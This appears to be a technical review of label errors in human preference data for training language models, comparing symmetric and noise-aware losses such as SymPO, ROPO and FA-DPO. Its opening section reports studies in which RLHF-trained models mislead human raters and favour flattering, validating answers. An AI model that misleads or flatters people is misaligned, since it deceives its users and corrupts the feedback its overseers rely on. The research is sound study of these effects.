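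*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people given three minutes per answer accepted as correct most of a trained model's wrong answers to questions about long passages. These people judged single answers rather than choosing between two, but the finding shows that error rates can exceed one half on a kind of example that a developer could recognise in advance.

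The largest body of evidence on real preference pairs concerns flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each response validated the user's claims and whether those claims deserved validation. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test examples. For each dataset, the team calculated how much more often people preferred the more validating response than the less validating one.

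| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for validation is harmless, since agreeing with a correct claim is usually right. The 23.4% figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is troubling. It implies that when one response was more validating than the other, users chose that one at least 62% of the time. If ties were as common for these claims as in the whole dataset, the share was about 74%. If the less validating response was the better one, the average flip rate on these pairs was well above half.

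That condition is uncertain because the two responses usually came from different models, and the more validating one may also have been clearer or more useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reduced this problem by rewriting responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, compared with 75–85% for language models acting as judges. On such pairs, human labels carry almost no information about which response is better, and the language models' labels are usually wrong if the sycophantic version is worse.

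The results also vary with how developers collect labels. As the stakes of the user's claim rise from low to high, the preference for validation grows from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrinks from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. A flip rate measured in one dataset may therefore be wrong for another, even for the same kind of pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that the bias may arise because annotators favour responses that match their own beliefs, which would make it strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. This conjecture fits the 16.3% figure for Chatbot Arena.

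Preference labels favor only some forms of flattery. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but accepted the user's framing of the problem no more often than the rejected ones.

Annotators may also be too trusting of factual statements. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowdworkers systematically overestimated how truthful statements were. This tendency favours a response that confidently asserts something false over one that leaves it out. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models add speculative details as their answers grow and so make more factual errors, which gives annotators more false statements to trust.

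### Disagreement without error

Annotators can disagree without either being wrong, since one may want a short answer and the other a detailed one. Zhang and colleagues read 50 diverging pairs from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and recorded every likely cause of disagreement. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the responses, such as false statements. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth in both.

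These percentages come from small counts (14% of 50 is seven pairs), and the researchers who sorted the pairs agreed only moderately on the causes. Even a larger sample of diverging pairs would not include mistakes that every annotator makes, because those cause no disagreement. The study shows that much disagreement reflects taste, but it cannot show that shared mistakes are rare.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adopts the random-draw reading, treating each label as the opinion of one person drawn from a population. If 25% of people sincerely prefer the shorter response to every prompt, two annotators will agree 62.5% of the time, the same rate as on the relabelled HH-RLHF pairs. The flip rate is zero on this reading, but 25% when measured against the majority's choice. A reward model trained with a symmetric loss would learn the majority's preference under either definition. Whether this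 counts as removing noise or ignoring a minority depends on why people disagreed.

Asking the same person again helps separate slips from stable opinions, as the three-day experiment did for slight preferences, but it does not show whether a stable answer reflects an opinion or a bias. Suppose a long response beats a short one in 62% of comparisons. The long response might be better by 0.5 in true reward, with annotators following the Bradley-Terry model without errors. Or the two might be equally good, with length adding 0.5 to how good a response appears. Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more labels would not distinguish them.

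*JudgmentBench* (2026) does not separate a preference for longer outputs from a preference for better ones, even though its designers knew which outputs they had made better. About 66% of annotators' advantage over guessing was associated with length, but the better outputs also tended to be longer, so this figure cannot show how often people chose an output merely because it was long. Measuring length bias requires pairs that differ in length but not in quality, and equal quality has to be established independently of the annotators.

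### Published noise ratios

Several papers nevertheless give a single percentage for the share of wrong labels in a dataset. In their paper on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues estimated this share with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a trained classifier rates as unlikely. Their estimates were 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, a dataset of preferences from online forums, but only 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

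Label format may explain this contrast better than annotator quality does. Pan and colleagues' method labels single responses. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single responses, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses was preferred. A good response can lose to an even better one, and a classifier given only the losing response will assign its label a low probability.

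This effect can be large even if annotators never err. Suppose the quality of each response is drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. A response of quality q then wins with probability q, so the best guess from q alone is that it wins if q exceeds one half. This guess is wrong for 25% of responses. If the two responses to each prompt are nearly equal in quality, the share of wrong guesses approaches 50%. Cleanlab's rule for flagging labels is somewhat different but has the same problem, so ratios of 39% and 48% are possible even in data without a single wrong comparison.

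*RLTHF* (2025) gives another estimate of label error in HH-RLHF. It trained a reward model on all the original labels and found that the model contradicted 25% of them. The dataset now has three quite different estimates, including the one from repeated labels.

| Estimate for HH-RLHF | What counts as a wrong label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RLTHF | a reward model trained on the labels contradicts it | 25% |
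| Repeated labels | it differs from a fixed better response, if errors are uniform and independent | 32% |
| Cleanlab | a classifier of single responses finds it implausible | 39% |

The share of human labels that a reward model contradicts can overstate the noise, because the model also makes mistakes, or understate it, because a model trained on biased labels learns and repeats the bias. RLTHF reports that flipping the contradicted labels improved the chatbots trained on them, and concludes that the flips corrected more labels than they made wrong.

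Even if that is true, most of the errors may remain. In the example with flip rates of 0.7 and 0.1, a flexible reward model's predictions differ from 14% of all labels. Flipping those labels corrects 8% of the dataset but introduces errors in another 6%, so the share of wrong labels falls only from 22% to 20%. The remaining errors are all on the pairs that most annotators got wrong, where every label now favours the wrong response.

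## Experiments with injected label errors

To measure the harm from label errors, researchers usually take a dataset they regard as clean, flip some of its labels before training, and test on unflipped labels. Most such experiments on preference data flip labels at a uniform rate. A few make the flips depend on the pair, but in a way that gives many pairs an error rate of 100%.

### Uniform flips on pairs of digits

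Nishimori and colleagues' method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), is DPO with a symmetric loss. They first compared losses on a toy problem in which a reward model scores images of handwritten digits and the true reward is the digit itself. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a 7 beats a 6 in 73% of comparisons, and then flipped up to 40% of the 10,000 training labels. The table shows how often the trained model gave the larger digit the higher score, averaged over five runs.

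| Labels flipped | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 92.2 | 77.7 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| 20% | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 80.9 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 70.8 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |

As the flip rate rises to 30%, accuracy falls by about 10 points with the ramp and sigmoid losses and by more than 23 with the logistic loss. At 40%, accuracy with the logistic loss is only 8 points better than guessing.

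Even without flips, the unhinged loss reaches only 77.7% accuracy, almost exactly what theory predicts. This loss pushes every reward to the top or bottom of the allowed range, so digits 5 to 9 share the highest reward and digits 0 to 4 the lowest. Of the 45 pairs of different digits, 25 include one digit from each group, and the model ranks these correctly. In the other 20, both digits have the same reward, so the ranking is right half the time on average. The expected accuracy is therefore 35/45, or 77.8%.

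The poor results of the logistic loss have a different cause from the failures in the theory. The logistic loss orders these digits by their share of wins, which is larger for a larger digit at any uniform flip rate below one half. With unlimited data, it would therefore rank all ten correctly, as the ramp and sigmoid losses would. The gap in the table must come from the limited data, which the network saw 100 times, often enough that it can memorise wrong labels. At a margin of −5, where the model firmly disagrees with the label, the gradient of the logistic loss is about 150 times as large as that of the sigmoid loss. The experiment is good evidence that symmetric losses resist memorisation, which the noise-tolerance theorem does not cover.

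### Uniform flips with language models

For their main test, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B separately on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's responses with reference responses. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won. It includes rDPO, a version of DPO that corrects the logistic loss for a known uniform flip rate.

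| Method | HH-RLHF, 0% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss has the highest win rate in both 40% columns. On UltraFeedback, its lead over DPO grows from 3.0 points with no flipped labels to 5.2 points at 40%, so less than half of the final lead comes from the injected noise. On HH-RLHF, the noise accounts for about half of its 2.5-point lead at 40%. The ramp loss is also symmetric, but its win rate on HH-RLHF falls more than DPO's and ends level with it.

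When rDPO is given the true flip rate, its expected loss on noisy labels equals the logistic loss on clean ones, so it has a guarantee against uniform noise much like that of a symmetric loss. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true rate, yet it did no better than DPO. Either the guarantee has little to do with performance at this scale, or the baseline has a bug. In the appendix, the rDPO formula has a minus sign before its second logarithm where the correction needs a plus, and the code may contain the same mistake.

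The datasets in the 0% columns have no added flips but keep their original errors. By the estimates described earlier, 25% to 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. The sigmoid loss is still ahead by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF, where symmetric losses would be expected to help if they were good at ignoring human errors. It is ahead by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, so human error is not a good explanation for the gap.

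Sampling luck is a poor explanation too, because DPO, rDPO and cDPO (another variant in the experiment) are identical at a flip rate of zero, and their win rates there differ by at most 0.2 points on each dataset. But the ten random seeds behind each figure vary only the generated responses, so they do not show how much retraining the model would change the result. All methods also used the same learning rate and β. The sigmoid loss is half as steep as the logistic loss at a margin of zero and flattens out at large margins, so it may have kept the model closer to its starting point, which can help even with perfect labels.

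The gap at 0% injected errors could also be small even if human errors did matter. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves a fifth of the original signal but lowers DPO's result on HH-RLHF by only about 5 points. A loss that removed all the harm from human errors might therefore gain just a few points on this measure. If annotators share their mistakes, no loss can remove that harm, so the gap could be zero even with many wrong labels.

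The journal version by Nishimori and colleagues reports "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high. That description fits these figures, because competing methods come close to the sigmoid loss in several conditions.

### ROPO, a nearly symmetric loss

One of those competitors, *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is older than SymPO. It addresses a problem with DPO, which gives full weight in training to pairs where the model already scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, although a wrong label is a likely reason for such scores. ROPO gives the highest weight to pairs whose two responses the model scores almost equally, and lowers the weight to about a quarter of that when the model scores the rejected response far higher.

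The loss with this property is a mixture,

ROPO loss = 0.25 × logistic loss + 3.48 × sigmoid loss,

at the setting used in the main experiments. The sigmoid part has 14 times the weight of the logistic part. For margins of 0, 1 and 3, the penalties for the two possible labels add up to 3.83, 3.89 and 4.26. The sum would be constant for a symmetric loss, and for the logistic loss alone it more than doubles over this range. ROPO is therefore close to symmetric at ordinary margins, but the sum keeps growing for larger ones. Liang and colleagues prove noise tolerance for the sigmoid part only. They keep some of the logistic loss because it produces less extreme preferences, which they think may protect minority views.

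The full method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss after each round of training. It then generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs, treats these responses as worse than the original ones, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss to the data.

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on two dialogue datasets and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of online posts. With 40% of the TL;DR labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a ROPO-trained Mistral-7B to the reference summaries 75.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for DPO. The difference was already 16 points without flips, from which they conclude that the original dataset must contain a lot of noise. But ROPO also trains on newly generated responses there, which could improve the model whether or not the labels are noisy.

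An ablation on UltraFeedback separates the components. Its figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model.

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

In Liang and colleagues' table, changing the loss adds 3.7 points at 40% flips, while filtering adds 1.7 and the new responses subtract 0.4. The loss also contributes most at 20%. These results contradict the paper's claim that filtering is the most effective part of the method. They also favor symmetric losses, since the sigmoid part distinguishes ROPO's loss from DPO's.

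Without flips, however, ROPO's loss does slightly worse than DPO here, whereas it beat DPO by 2.6 points on the same dataset in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is not exact, because the DPO figure of 90.6 comes from an earlier published model. Still, the disagreement is another reason to give little weight to small gaps at 0% flips.

Filtering is more sensitive than the loss to the kind of noise. It works if wrong labels tend to have a high loss, as they do under uniform noise once the model has learned the general pattern. On TL;DR, flipped labels made up 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. However, if most annotators prefer a fluent but mistaken answer, the model learns to prefer it too. The pairs with the highest loss are then the ones that a careful annotator labelled correctly, and filtering would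 remove them.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of instance-dependent noise on language models. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates the flip rate of every pair and includes it in the loss. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. FA-DPO combines p with the estimated flip rate ε, as in the noise model described earlier, and minimises

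−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

With ε = 0, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. With ε = 0.5, it is the same for every p, so the pair has no effect on training. With ε above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded label, which no symmetric loss can do on its own.

A logistic regression estimates ε from six features of the pair: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and rewards. Swapping the responses does not change any of these features.

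The labels alone can't distinguish a correct model from one that ranks every pair backwards. Replacing the preference probability p by 1 − p and the flip probability ε by 1 − ε leaves the probability of the recorded label unchanged, so a reversed ranking fits the data equally well if almost all labels are estimated to be flipped. FA-DPO therefore starts with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels, then alternates between training the flip estimator and training the chatbot. In a test with 20% flips, accuracy was 97–99% with this warm-up and 77–85% without it.

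To create noise, Xu and colleagues scored each pair from 0 to 1 based on the features above and flipped the label if the score exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the scoring so that the desired share of pairs passed this threshold. The first results are for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, and win rate is how often it beats the model from before preference training.

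| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9 | 64.4 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 67.3 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 69.8 |

FA-DPO's accuracy is almost 17 points above ROPO's, and the other two methods are barely above chance. The methods rank in the same order on larger models. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.0% accuracy with DPO, 66.6% with ROPO and 78.9% with FA-DPO. Response quality differs much less for Pythia, where FA-DPO's win rate is only 2.5 points higher than ROPO's.

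Nearly symmetric losses did poorly in this experiment, but the threshold makes the noise a special case of instance-dependent noise. A pair with a score of 0.81 is always flipped and one with a score of 0.79 never is, so every flip rate is either 1 or 0. In the theory of symmetric losses, the flipped pairs have a weight of −1. The guarantee could hold for pairs with flip rates such as 0.2 or 0.4, but the experiment contains none.

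At a flip rate of 1, the recorded labels are consistent, and a flexible model should learn them. The results on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the better response is easy to recognise, suggest that this happened. A model that learned every flip would get every test pair of the flipped kinds wrong and the rest right.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy if the model learned every flip | DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
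|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 80 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 70 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 99.0 |
| 40% | 60 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 |

DPO and ROPO both stay within four points of the prediction. Their accuracy falls by about one point for each percentage point of flipped labels, and the choice between their losses makes little difference. This agrees with the theory, since no loss can recover the clean label without extra information when the flip rate is above one half.

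FA-DPO had information about what determined the flips. Xu and colleagues restricted its estimator to the length features in these runs, to imitate a developer who does not know exactly what causes the errors. But length was one of the features that determined the flips, and the estimator is a logistic model like the one that produced them. The near-perfect accuracy on HH_Golden implies that the length features were enough to distinguish most flipped pairs from the others. A harder test would make the errors depend on something the estimator's features don't measure, such as whether a response contains a factual mistake.

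Before flipping any UltraFeedback labels, the team removed pairs whose responses had nearly equal scores, which cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. People are most likely to err on such pairs, so removing them limits how far the results apply to human annotators. The runs with no flipped labels used the full training set, so they aren't a clean baseline for the others. FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback is higher with 40% of labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%), perhaps because a flipping rule that affects more pairs is easier to detect.

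ROPO is also an imperfect stand-in for symmetric losses, because it keeps some logistic loss and Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they used its filtering and new responses or only its loss. On the larger models, it was 1.6 to 2.6 points more accurate than DPO at both flip rates tested. Its clearest success was in generation. With 10% flips on HH_Golden, ROPO's win rate was 81.2%, while DPO's fell from 87.0% to 34.1%, even though the two ranked test pairs about equally well. The nearly symmetric loss may have limited how much a minority of consistent errors could distort the chatbot. But ROPO's win rate was lower with no flips, at 70.5%, so these figures are unstable.

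### Simulated robots

Preference learning is also common in robotics, where the annotator compares two short recordings of behaviour instead of two texts. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk and run from such comparisons. A program chose the recording with the higher true reward, and the team corrupted 10% to 40% of its choices in several ways. Some errors fell on pairs of similar recordings, some depended on how much force the robot applied to its joints, and some fell on pairs that the current reward model was least able to separate.

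The study tested RIME, a method designed for uniform noise that detects wrong labels and filters them out. Under some kinds of feature-dependent noise, RIME's performance fell substantially, and methods with no protection against noise outperformed it in most settings. This supports the doubt about ROPO's filter, because both methods rely on wrong labels looking different from correct ones, and errors that follow a pattern look like real preferences.

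For a walking robot, however, instance-dependent errors linked to joint forces did less harm than uniform errors, and the gap widened as the noise increased. The average flip rate was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from which pairs were mislabeled.

Li and colleagues trained their reward models with the logistic loss, and some of their flip rates again exceed one half. For hard-to-separate pairs, they flip the label of every pair below a threshold and of none above it. For similar recordings, one version sets the flip rate to 1 divided by the squared distance between the two, capped at 1, so the most similar pairs always get the wrong label. To be wrong every time, an annotator would have to tell the recordings apart and then choose the worse one. An annotator who couldn't tell them apart would guess and be right half of the time.

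### Robust losses in image classification

Researchers have tested symmetric losses more thoroughly on images. With more than two classes, a loss is symmetric if the penalties for all possible labels add up to a constant. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares many losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The table shows the accuracy of three of them on clean test labels. Cross-entropy is the many-class form of the logistic loss, NCE+RCE is the sum of two symmetric losses, and NCE+VCE replaces the second with the paper's own loss.

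| Training labels | Cross-entropy | NCE+RCE | NCE+VCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.5 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| 40% wrong, uniform | 58.5 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| 40% wrong, instance-dependent | 57.3 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| 60% wrong, uniform | 39.2 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| 60% wrong, instance-dependent | 37.8 | 71.6 | 74.0 |
| Human errors, noisiest set | 62.0 | 80.1 | 81.3 |

Making the noise instance-dependent lowers the scores of the symmetric losses by less than one point when 40% of the labels are wrong, but by more than eight points when 60% are wrong. *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) described a sharp drop for standard robust losses under such noise, and the table suggests that the size of the drop depends on the amount of noise.

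The reason is probably that the correct label is no longer the most common one. Uniform noise at 60% spreads the errors over nine wrong classes, so the correct class is still six times as common as any other. Instance-dependent noise can send most of an image's errors to a single wrong class, which then outnumbers the correct one. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) points out that the standard way of generating such noise cannot keep the correct class the most common once the average flip rate exceeds one half. The 60% results are therefore another case where the guarantee's conditions do not hold.

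The reassuring results at 40% noise are weaker evidence about preference data than they seem. Wang and colleagues generate label errors with a method from *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020), which draws each image's flip rate at random from a bell curve around the chosen average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The image's content doesn't affect this rate, only which wrong class the image receives. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so if a developer applied the method to preference pairs, their content would have no effect on the errors, and the random flip rates would average out to ordinary uniform noise.

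The human labels are better evidence because people's errors depend on the picture. On these labels, NCE+RCE beats cross-entropy by 18 points. Under 40% uniform noise, where cross-entropy does slightly worse than on the human labels, NCE+RCE beats it by 27 points. By this rough comparison, a symmetric loss keeps about two thirds of its benefit when people make the errors.

Even that may be too optimistic for language models. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from scratch and saw every image 120 times, so they had many chances to memorise errors. Wang and colleagues also trained a pretrained network for only ten rounds on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with naturally occurring label errors. There, NCE+RCE scored 69.1% and cross-entropy 68.1%. Preference training also starts from a pretrained model and often passes over the data only once, so a gain of a few points, as on HH-RLHF,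 is more plausible than the 27 points on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues also explain why a loss need not be exactly symmetric. Let u be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Their variation ratio is the loss's steepest slope divided by its shallowest slope, as u goes from 0 to 1. The sigmoid loss equals 1 − u, a straight line, so its ratio is 1. The logistic loss, −log u, becomes infinitely steep near zero, so its ratio is infinite. Their variation cross-entropy (VCE),

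−log(u + a),

lies between the two, with a ratio of (1 + a)/a.

They prove that a loss still leads to full confidence in the correct label if its ratio is at most the probability of the correct label divided by that of the most common wrong one. For a preference pair with a fixed clean label and flip rate ε, this limit is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 at a flip rate of 20%, 1.5 at 40% and 1.04 at 49%. A developer who knew that no pair had a flip rate above 40% could use VCE with a = 2 instead of a symmetric loss. The result applies to models that can score every pair freely, so it does not cover conflicts between pairs in a reward model.

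FA-DPO uses the same loss. For a given flip rate ε below one half, its formula is VCE with a = ε/(1 − 2ε), apart from a constant. At ε = 0.4 this gives a = 2, the limit above. As ε approaches one half, the loss approaches a rescaled sigmoid loss. FA-DPO therefore treats clean-looking pairs much as DPO does and very noisy ones much as SymPO does.

### The missing test

No published experiment seems to compare a purely symmetric loss with the logistic loss when labels are deliberately flipped at rates that vary across preference pairs but stay below one half. Work on content-dependent errors has mostly proposed new methods. For example, *One Goal, Many Challenges* uses several training objectives at once to separate true preferences from different sources of bias.

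The digit experiment comes closest to testing errors that depend on the example, though by accident. If the clean label marks the larger digit, sampling labels from the Bradley-Terry model makes 8.6% of them wrong before any are flipped. The error rate is 27% for neighbouring digits and almost zero for 9 against 0. On these labels, the symmetric sigmoid and ramp losses beat the logistic loss by 1.4 and 2.4 points. When 40% of the labels are also flipped, the error rates range from 40% to 45% across digit pairs, and the symmetric losses lead by more than 10 points.

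But these errors are the mildest kind. They are most frequent near ties and don't depend on any irrelevant feature, so with unlimited data both types of loss would recover the correct order. The theory predicts a real difference between the two types when errors depend on an irrelevant feature such as length.

A better experiment would compare several kinds of noise with the same average flip rate, for example 25%. The table gives predictions for a simple case with unlimited data. This case uses the responses and reward model from the earlier length-bias example, in which only accuracy determines the clean label and the better response is longer half of the time. The sigmoid loss again has an adjustable slope c. In the last row, the model can also recognise the pairs that most annotators get wrong.

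| Flip rates | Misranked, logistic | Misranked, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every pair | 0% | 0% |
| 5% for clear pairs, rising to 45% near ties | 0% | 0% |
| 5% if the better response is longer, 45% if it is shorter | 26% | 11% at c = 1, 1% at c = 10 |
| 10% on three quarters of the pairs, 70% on the rest | 25% | 25% |

The losses perform differently only under the third kind of noise, and most existing experiments use noise that resembles the first or last kind. The prediction also depends on the slope. A team that tested the sigmoid loss only at a low β, or stopped training early, might find a modest benefit and wrongly conclude that symmetry helps little.

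To run this test on language models, a team would need clean labels that do not come from annotators' opinions. Pairs of programs would work, since automated tests can show which one is correct. With a small change, the team could use Xu and colleagues' noise generator. Instead of applying a threshold, they would scale its scores to between 0.05 and 0.45 and use each score as the probability of flipping that label. The team should tune β and the learning rate separately for each loss, repeat the training with different seeds, and report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Comparing training with one pass over the data to training with many would show how much of any advantage comes from resisting memorisation.

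A first version could reuse the handwritten digits and run in minutes. Half the images would be brighter, and the labels would be wrong more often when the smaller digit is brighter.

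## What extra information can restore the guarantee

Instance-dependent noise weakens the guarantee because pairs with different flip rates count differently in training. A developer who knew every flip rate could undo this by reweighting the pairs. Finding the rates is hard because they can't be determined from a single label per pair.

### Undoing the unequal weights

Under a symmetric loss, the expected loss on a recorded label is (1 − 2ε(x)) ℓ(z) + Kε(x), where z is the margin on the clean label. Dividing by 1 − 2ε(x) leaves ℓ(z) plus a term that does not depend on the model. As Menon and colleagues proved, averaging over pairs then gives

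average of [recorded loss / (1 − 2ε(x))] = clean risk + constant.

This holds for each scoring function separately, so it also covers restricted model classes. In the earlier three-response example, the correct order is A, B, C, and the flip rates are 0.45 for A–B, 0.40 for A–C and 0.05 for B–C. The unhinged loss ranks B first if it is not corrected. The correction weights of 10, 5 and 1.1 make all three pairs count equally, so the rewards for A, B and C are proportional to 2, 0 and −2, which is the correct order. All smooth losses start training in this direction, so the correction also works when training is short.

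Weighting increases variance. Suppose the losses of two reward models differ by 1 on some pair. After weighting by w, the difference is w in favour of the better model if the label is correct, and w in favour of the worse model if it is wrong. The difference averages 1, as it should, but its variance is w² − 1.

| Flip rate | Weight | Variance per label | Labels needed to match one label at 0.05 |
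|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 24 | about 100 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 99 | about 420 |

In the three-response example, the weighted unhinged loss needs about 280 labels per pair to have a 95% chance of scoring A above B.

The problem is worse for near-ties. If the clean label is fixed and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the correction weight is about 2 divided by the reward gap, so a gap of 0.02 gives a weight of about 100. If very small gaps are as common as slightly larger ones, the average squared weight is infinite. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) lists a standard condition, Tsybakov noise, that lets flip rates approach one half on only a limited share of examples. These near-ties can satisfy that condition and still make the variance infinite.

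Correcting for the flips that the Bradley-Terry model already predicts may not be desirable. As noted earlier, the uncorrected weights roughly match the true reward lost, whereas the correction gives a misranked near-tie the same weight as a serious mistake. A developer who wants a better chatbot could therefore treat Bradley-Terry choices as the clean labels and correct only for the extra flips caused by carelessness or bias.

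Overestimating a pair's error rate does more harm than underestimating it. If the true rate is ε and the estimate is ε̂, the pair gets a weight of (1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε̂) instead of 1. For a true rate of 0.45, an estimate of 0.40 makes the pair count half as much as it should, and an estimate of 0.49 makes it count five times as much. An estimate of 0.51 gives a weight of −5, which pushes training towards the wrong answer.

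If the error is in the rate for A–B, the low estimate still gives the order A, B, C under the unhinged loss. The estimate of 0.49 gives A, C, B, which puts the poor response C above B even though 95% of labels rank B higher. Capping the weights is a sensible precaution, because even with 600 checked pairs of the same kind, we can estimate a rate of 0.45 only to within about four percentage points.

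The algebra also works for flip rates above one half, as long as the rate is known. A flip rate of 0.7 gives a weight of −2.5, which amounts to reversing the label and weighting it by 2.5. This leaves open what kind of data could be used to estimate such a rate.

### Several labels for each pair

If annotators err independently and most of them are right, their agreement rate A determines the flip rate, as described earlier, and the correction weight is 1/√(2A − 1). Shared mistakes can violate both assumptions.

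A few labels cannot determine the flip rate of a single pair. If the true flip rate is 0.45, three annotators will still all agree 26% of the time, which gives an estimated rate of zero. The developer has to pool similar pairs, such as all comparisons of code security, and assume that they share a flip rate.

Even then, agreement between two labels is a weak signal for noisy pairs, because it rises only from 50.5% at a flip rate of 0.45 to 52% at 0.40. Telling these two flip rates apart takes about 4,300 pairs with two labels each, compared with about 380 pairs whose correct answers are known.

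A majority vote is simpler but achieves less. With five votes, flip rates of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45 fall to 0.001, 0.32 and 0.41. The most reliable pair then counts about five times as much as the least reliable, down from nine times, and the unhinged loss still ranks B above A.

### Features of the pair or the annotator

A developer could instead predict flip rates from features such as length, subject or reading time. FA-DPO does this with features of the two responses. The difficulty is that the labels reveal only a product. If p is the share of attentive annotators who prefer the first response and both labels flip at rate ε, the recorded share differs from one half by

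(1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

A recorded majority of 55% for the first response could mean that annotators are nearly indifferent and never err, or that 75% of them prefer it and 40% of labels are flipped.

A feature can separate the two factors if it affects errors but not preferences. Suppose a company assigns pairs to annotators at random times, and majorities average 60% in the first hour of a shift and 55% in the last. The factor 1 − 2ε is twice as large in the first hour as in the last, so labels from the last hour need twice the correction weight. Comparing majorities across subjects does not show whether labels for code are more reliable than labels for poetry, because the responses may differ more in quality in one subject than in the other. Comparing them by response length has the same problem, since a longer response may really be better. Annotators' confidence is no substitute, as the study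 of programmers showed.

Other methods add assumptions about the form of the noise. In *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026) assume that an example's flip rate is the same for either clean label, so they need to estimate only one rate per example. They show that the corrected loss then recovers the clean risk, even with a non-symmetric loss such as cross-entropy. For preference pairs, the assumption is harmless if the clean label is fixed, but it can fail if clean labels are random draws.

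In such methods, estimating the flip rates is harder than correcting the loss. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) noted that early extensions of loss correction to instance-dependent noise relied heavily on estimating these rates. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), methods that estimate one set of flip rates for the whole dataset performed much worse under instance-dependent noise than under uniform noise.

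### Filtering out suspicious labels

Filtering avoids estimating an error rate for each pair. An ideal filter would remove every label that contradicts the majority for its pair. The remaining labels would give weights of 0.55 to A–B, 0.60 to A–C and 0.95 to B–C, instead of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With these weights, even the unhinged loss would rank A first.

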